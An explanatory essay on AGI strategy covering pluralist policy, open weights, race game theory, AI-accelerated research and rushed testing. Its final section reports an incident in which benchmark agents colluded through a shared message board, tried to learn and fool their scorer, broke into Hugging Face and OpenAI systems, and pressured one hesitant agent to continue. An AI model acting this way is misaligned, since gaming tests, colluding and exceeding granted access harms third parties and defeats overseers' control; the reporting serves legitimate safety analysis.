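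Inspections are one answer to cheating, along with sanctions and sabotage against anyone caught. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also gives governments a reason to comply, because a government that believed superintelligence would kill its own leaders would see nothing to gain from building it in secret. But that reason applies only to governments that accept the argument, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. If only some leaders changed their minds, a government that still saw superintelligence as a prize might agree to a halt under pressure and then cheat.

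Suspicion of cheating could damage a halt almost as much as cheating itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project might have to choose between keeping the halt, possibly allowing that project to finish, and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A leader who thinks every builder would lose control should keep the halt and try to stop the secret project, but one who puts that risk at 10 percent might decide to race.

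## The case for many builders and no single endgame

Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which treats AI development as a race with a finish line. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that metaphors about AI misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. Pluralists about AI think no single invention can settle the contest, so nobody has to control a winning system. Countries could then handle AI much as they handled earlier technologies, with many builders and laws about how people use the products.

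Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for many builders and no single endgame in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of it.

### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and the slower work of reorganising a business around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed. Similarly, a hospital could buy a new model in a day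 but spend years connecting it to patient records, retraining staff and settling who pays for its mistakes.

On this view, a country gains little from building AGI first. Narayanan rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI on these grounds in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He argued that the economic benefits depend on adoption, which no laboratory can speed up by releasing a better model. Even a superintelligent drug designer would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

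Some of the pair's other arguments have held up less well. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* put ten professional forecasters 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie, down from a gap of 20 points in spring 2025. That tie is consistent with the pair's prediction, which a clear win for the bots would contradict.

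In his keynote, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science. Three months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, so AI may still be worse at work that is hard to grade. But the case for a slow transition now has to rest on slow adoption and how much of the work still needs people.

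### Building defences

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation, which for them includes export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, would fail. The main techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. They also think it would leave everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws, much as widespread use of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

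They prefer resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. A model can't distinguish a shop's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put most of the protection in email filters and browsers.

Vitalik Buterin reaches similar policies from nearly the opposite starting point. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls AI fundamentally different from other technologies, and Bitcoinist reported in January 2025 that he had warned superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The essay introduced "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, his plan to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, especially those that don't need a central authority to run them.

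*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) divides defensive technologies into four groups, which protect against physical attack (such as fortifications and the Starlink satellite network), protect against disease (such as better vaccines), protect computers, and protect people's access to reliable information. Buterin thinks that places which are easy to defend tend to have freer governments, and contrasts seafaring island powers with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. Investment in defensive technologies has been small so far. 80,000 Hours advertised a 12-week programme for founders of defensive companies whose organisers could invest $250,000 in each company, while a frontier training run costs thousands of times that amount.

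In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out what governments should pay for. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get AI tools to find their own security flaws, and outsiders would earn rewards for reporting other flaws. To guard against biological attacks, governments would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, and expose gaps by having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would be useful even against attackers who didn't use AI.

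Liability would make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. According to Coinlive, Buterin would apply it to users, businesses that offer AI services, and the developers who build the models. Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious, because it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor also want safety rules for each industry, and cite self-driving cars as evidence that these can work. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

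Competition law would help keep any one company from controlling the models that everyone else depends on. For pluralists, it also protects the public from a cartel, though companies that want to slow down together consider it an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor would have several regulators rather than one in charge of everything.

Advocates of resilience admit that governments have done little to build it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by signing an order. The hospitals with the weakest security probably also have the least money and staff to improve it.

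### Open weights as a check on power

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can easily take the model away. When Anthropic had to switch off two of its models in June, a business running an open model on its own computers would have kept running it as usual.

Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries less about rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-powered hacking and a few companies using fear of AI to exclude everyone else. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* similarly fears that strict controls would favour the firms with the best political connections. Forethought preferred several Western projects to one for a related reason. Open models also let outside researchers look for dangers that otherwise only the developer's staff could study.

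Open weights are a weaker check than they appear, because they spread the model but not the computing power to run it. A university with a copy of a frontier model might run a hundred instances, while the developer runs a million. Whoever pays to train the next version can also decide not to release it.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously encouraging such releases for now, while preparing to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. But a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases, not undo past ones. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, also starts from uncertainty about how AI will develop. It would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open, including on tools for verifying agreements it might later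 want to make. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would permanently remove one of those options.

### If attackers move first

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the argument about slow economic change but thinks AI's risks may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce before using a new model, and say that misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mostly strengthened security because defenders had better access to their own systems.

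They don't expect this transition to be smooth. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Restricting the newest models might give defenders a short head start, since open-weight models are only months behind. A large software company might fix its security flaws in that time, while a rural hospital might not know it had any.

Biological attacks are harder to recover from, because protecting people takes longer than patching software. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives governments several chances to intervene. But Buterin's hope that defence can keep up does not hold for every weapon, since nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

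Having more builders also creates more chances for a terrible mistake. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent chance each, five developers give about a 5 percent chance and 50 give about 40 percent. If any developer can act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger may also end up making the decision, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Pluralists can answer that a mistake by one of 50 small developers would do less damage than a mistake by a company whose AI runs in nearly every device. That is true of a service outage, but a small developer could do as much damage as a large one if its mistake started a pandemic or produced an AI that nobody could stop.

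Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because an AI would have to perform reliably on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. But the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach gained access without anyone granting it. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. This is a large omission for an AGI strategy, since fear of military defeat is one of the main reasons governments give for racing.

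In January 2025 Buterin proposed a "soft pause" as a fallback if defence is not enough. It would cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He had rejected slowing or pausing AI in the 2024 interview, and has since defended the idea that a leading company should stop unilaterally.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve people. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers to decide. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies can worry less about its citizens' wages.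 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes so many jobs that people can no longer afford basic necessities. No single system or event would cause the loss of control, so there might never be an obvious moment to intervene.

This is a serious problem for pluralists because competition drives the process. A monopoly could keep people in charge at some cost to its profits, but a company with 50 rivals might not survive if it did the same.

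Narayanan replies that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if every system did as its makers intended. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, and thinks it is far too early to stop trying. Buterin also wants to keep people closely involved. In February 2026 he criticised an autonomous AI agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. In a May interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom to decide.

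Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to do much to keep people in control of AI, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That protection would disappear as AI became reliable. Laws would then have to keep people in charge, and a country with such laws might lose business to one without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which would require more central authority than many pluralists want.

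*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost influence. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might well vote to stop AI progress while their votes still counted. Narayanan expects a stronger political backlash if workers accept that AI will take their jobs.

### Signs of a gradual or sudden transition

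Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. How much faster AI research could go depends on how much of it still needs people. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Doing that third 100 times as fast would speed up the whole job only 1.5 times. If AI could do 99 percent of the work 100 times as fast, the job would go 50 times as fast.

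Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested the part of AI research that is hardest to automate. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped their best ideas after testing them on poor data, and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work. Kapoor and his teammate Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate. They plan to repeat the test regularly with new models.

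| What to watch | Evidence for a gradual transition | Evidence for a sudden one |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research | Agents keep failing on new, unpublished questions | The original authors start accepting the agents' papers |
| AI companies that automate nearly every research task | Progress stays limited by the work people still do | Progress jumps when people leave the process |
| Reliability | It keeps improving more slowly than ability | It catches up, and businesses remove human checks |
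| Medicine, law and other high-stakes work | Years pass between a capable model and its wide use | Wide use follows within months |

Narayanan's team found that reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan added that Anthropic's own chart still showed no research at its highest level of automation. He wrote that even if individual tasks were fully automated, people would still do the work between them, which would help people stay in control. Full recursive self-improvement could end that control, and he thinks regulators should target it rather than computing thresholds. Amodei's speed limit and Casar's "skinny bill" have much the same target, so people who disagree about superintelligence could support the same law.

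Evidence for a sudden change grew in November. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models were also improving at work that is hard to score. Many people shortened their forecasts in response, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would come before hospitals have decided how to use the previous generation of models.

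## Is a lead decisive, and is racing rational?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country to gain little from building AGI first, while Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might decide everything. This disagreement matters because people take bigger risks for a bigger prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how dangerous a race to powerful AI would be.

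### How much safety a lead buys

In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

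A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader must choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, so it can choose complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

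With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried to raise its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if the leader won. Halving the enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20 percent. An offer to share the benefits of AGI, like Amodei's, could therefore make a race much safer if the rival believed it.

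The value of a lead also depends on how long the precautions take. If complete safety would take a year, a three-month lead gives *d* = 0.25, and with enmity of 0.5 the leader can take half the precautions. If complete safety would take five years, the same lead allows only a tenth of them. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years, a lead of a few months would allow only a small fraction of the precautions.

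Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random and compared races with different numbers of teams and amounts of information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
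| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger here partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. They don't add danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Kreps, however, wanted rivals to see more of each other's progress so that they would be less likely to blunder into war. Openness could therefore make war less likely but careless development more likely.

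### Two kinds of race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody will build the AI. Whether two countries could both refrain depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, gives each country a payoff of 0 if neither builds superintelligence. A country gains as much by winning with an aligned system as it loses if its rival wins with one. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries suffer the disaster.

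In the tables below, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and the disaster −9. Each cell gives country A's average payoff, then country B's. In the first table, the chance of losing control is 5 percent.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| A races | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. In the second table, the chance of losing control is 20 percent.

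| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| A races | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, also called a stag hunt. Each country races only if it expects the other to. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, but can each catch a hare alone.

The game changes when racing alone stops being worthwhile, which happens when the chance of losing control reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from the disaster. The threshold is 1 percent if the disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 50 percent for someone who cares equally about both. One reader suggested that some of the people in charge might care equally about both, since superintelligence could save them personally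 from dying of old age.

Hunter Ash argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly built one that worked, so Ash thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which is mainly a reply to Ash, argues that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a country cannot lose to a rival that isn't building.

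That is correct, but the countries need to trust each other more when losing is worse. In the second table, a country should hold back only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing were four times as bad as winning is good, it would need to be about 67 percent sure. With the original payoffs and an 11 percent chance of losing control, just above the threshold, it would need to be 90 percent sure. So Ash's worry about a secret project is still a serious obstacle to an agreement, even if the race is a stag hunt.

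### What RAND's models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model meant to be neutral enough for people on both sides of the debate to use. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first country to do so gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is also positive because it can eventually use the technology too. If either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

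Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore improves a country's chance by 0.5 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *A* is the value of being first, *B* is the value of being second, and *c* is each country's loss from the danger. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.3 × 60 = 18. If *c* is 10, both will accelerate. If *c* is 30, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

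In this model, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, however large *c* is, because one reckless project creates as much danger as two. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues say that relaxing it could change the result. If a second reckless project made a disaster much more likely, a country might have good reason to hold back even if its rival didn't.

They also consider a race over many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. In the example above, accelerating gains 18 and costs 10. If each country chooses one pace for the whole race and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if it earns at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn at least 8 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets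 closer, and harder still if the faster developer earns more in the meantime, which seems likely when customers want the best model.

Two countries could also agree to be cautious, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries are better off when both are cautious than when both accelerate, but each must be able to detect cheating.

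Root starts with a bleaker game, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root adds dangers that both countries share. Abraham and colleagues, however, found that repetition could support cooperation, so the effect of repeated play depends on what the countries can do to each other and what they gain between rounds.

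The games can't show how much being first is worth. If the second country gets nearly the same benefits a few months later, *A* and *B* are close, and even a small risk makes racing a mistake.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly small. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused.

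Comparisons of public models probably understate the lead of the best companies, which use stronger models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies also run their AIs with vastly more computing power than customers can. A rival that matches a company's public model may still be well behind that company's research team.

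A lead of a few months also matters more when AI improves quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on software tasks that a computer could mark. The best models had about a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, whereas in March 2025 the limit was about one hour. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means tasks 1.8 times as long, a six-month lead 3.2 times, and a one-year lead ten times. Being able to complete software tasks ten times as long would be worth a great deal of money, but it is a long way from being able to defeat a great power.

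### Can AI research speed itself up?

The case for a decisive lead depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the closest look yet at how far a company has progressed towards it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed, but this is uncertain because different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

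Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that some of its lead is knowledge a competitor could get from reading a report.

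METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

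AI is already very good at some parts of AI development. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also had a group of AI agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

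AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals, both in engineering and in research. Claude is getting better at smaller decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It judged the model's choice better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have chosen better, so the comparison favors the models.

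METR found that models showed poor judgement when asked to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues' agents also failed at open-ended research. If people still have to choose the direction of research, their judgement limits how fast it can go. Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from patient trial and error, which AI can increasingly do, and that AI's research judgement may improve as its other abilities have.

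Even full automation might not produce runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. A shortage of computing power could stop the loop, because even a million automated researchers would need chips to run experiments. Davidson thinks METR's results rule out the most pessimistic version of this objection, since AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without computing power growing any faster. The shortage could still become serious later.

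Davidson now expects full automation sooner than before, but is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating afterward. If it didn't, Davidson expects automation would still make progress two to three times as fast, so a six-month lead would equal 12 to 18 months of progress at the old pace.

If progress did keep accelerating, the gap could grow much larger. Suppose a company takes six months to build its first fully automated generation of AI, and each later generation takes 30 percent less time than the one before. A rival follows the same path six months later. After a year the leader has finished two generations and the follower one. After 18 months the leader has finished six and the follower two. If every generation instead took six months, the leader would never be more than one generation ahead.

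Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and call for experiments to improve them. Some forecasters still give dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

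Extending a trend assumes that nothing will interrupt it. Anthropic says progress could stall if research judgement does not improve with more computing power and data, or if chips and electricity run short. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving on the same curve. But according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so steady progress on them may be weak evidence that AI is gaining the research judgement it still lacks.

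### How a follower could catch up

Theft is the quickest way to close a gap. In the example above, a follower that stole the leader's latest weights after 18 months would gain four generations at once. But with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies and would do its own research more slowly. If the leader kept accelerating, the stolen model might be out of date within weeks.

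Imitation is slower but harder to prevent. A follower can avoid the leader's failed experiments, hire its staff, learn from published research and train on its models' answers. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether rivals will keep copying breakthroughs quickly or find it slower and more expensive. Amodei's estimate of the American lead suggests that Chinese companies have kept up fairly well so far, whether by copying or by their own research. But they had public models to learn from. A leader that kept its best system to itself would give imitators less to work with, though it would lose the revenue from selling that system.

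Limited computing power could help either the leader or a follower. If the leader runs short of chips for experiments, a follower can catch up by repeating work the leader has already done. But if the leader also has most of the world's chips, the shortage hurts the follower more. Export controls are partly an attempt to ensure this.

The time it takes to manufacture weapons gives a follower more time to catch up. A better model can design a drone in an afternoon, but the leader still has to build a factory, obtain materials, test the drone and train people to use it. If this takes three years and the leader's advantage lasts one, the follower will have similar designs before the leader has many weapons. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War leaves out this delay, because the American-led coalition already had its superior weapons in the field. Superintelligence might make factories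 much faster to build, perhaps by directing huge numbers of robots, but existing factories would have to make the first robots.

Software attacks are an exception, since a leader could use them almost immediately. A short lead could therefore be more dangerous in cyberwarfare than in conventional war. The power the leader gained would depend on how quickly the victim could restore its systems and whether it could retaliate by other means.

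### Dominating a nuclear-armed rival

To impose its will on a nuclear power, a leader in AGI would have to be confident of surviving the response. It would need to find submarines at sea and missile launchers hidden on land, then destroy or disable nearly all of them before anyone could order a launch. Its missile defences would have to stop any missiles launched by the rest.

Destroying all of a rival's launchers requires near-perfect reliability. Suppose the rival has 300 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, three will survive, and if the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5 percent. With 99.9 percent reliability, it rises only to 74 percent. Good missile defences would improve these odds, but they would take years to build, and the rival could see them being built.

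The attacker might avoid this problem with a single cyberattack on the rival's command system, but that attack would have to work the first time, and testing it properly on the real system could reveal the plan. The rival could also prepare by sending more missiles to sea, or by giving submarine commanders authority to fire if they lost contact with home. These precautions would reduce the chance of a successful first strike but increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

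Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could do all this, while Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could. For Aschenbrenner to be right, the new weapons would have to work almost perfectly, and the leader would have to build enough of them before its rival caught up or attacked the project.

Even without disarming its rival, the leader could become far richer, attract the rival's allies and control the most important technologies. But a country with a few surviving nuclear weapons could still refuse demands that threatened its existence. North Korea is tiny and poor compared with the United States, yet its small arsenal makes invading it extremely dangerous.

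If nuclear deterrence survives, winning is worth less, which could change whether racing makes sense. In the RAND example, being first was worth 60 more than being second, so a country that accelerated alone gained 18. If the difference were only 20, it would gain 6. That is less than the 10 each country would lose from the danger, so mutual caution would become stable. Countermeasures like those Frelinger and Mueller recommend could have a similar effect, since a rival would gain less from weapons its opponent already knew how to stop.

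However, governments will act on what they think the prize is worth, and they may be wrong. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. Suppose instead that China thinks being first is worth 20 more than being second, but the United States thinks it is worth 60 more. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. China will then accelerate too, although it would have held back if the United States had.

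## What does rushing risk, and what would more time buy?

The race models represent the risk of rushing as a single number. In a company, that risk comes from ordinary decisions, such as how long to test a model or whether to stop a run when something looks odd. Several such decisions went wrong in 2026, and the companies published enough about them to suggest which problems more time would solve.

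### Where haste does its damage

Testing is easy to shorten because it comes last, when the product already seems to work. By 2025, outside testers were getting only days or weeks with new models, and the public could wait even longer for the results. In April 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". People were already using the model by then, so any danger that readers spotted in the report would have been found too late to fix before release.

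Fear of a rival can lead a company to release a model sooner. After Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. According to a Built In article sharply critical of OpenAI, the company then rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known risks.

A hurried company may also use a new model that no one yet understands to build the next one. If the model tends to cheat and it writes training data or tests for its successor, the successor may learn to cheat too and be harder to catch. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small precaution against this. The problem is probably more urgent at some companies than at others. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end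 acceleration of AI research, although AI was taking over parts of the work.

Good security also takes time. It has to prevent theft and, increasingly, stop a company's own models from getting out, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task asks a model to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (separate running copies of its models) and meant to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet. Many of the tasks had no solution; the benchmark's makers estimated the share at roughly 30 to 40 percent, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

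Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through shared software and used it as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents then broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

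The agents did not need to do any of this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was one of the investigators, and his summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) says the agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got their answers. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

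Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it recognised it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. A few agents read the board, concluded that the others were behaving unethically, and refused to take part.

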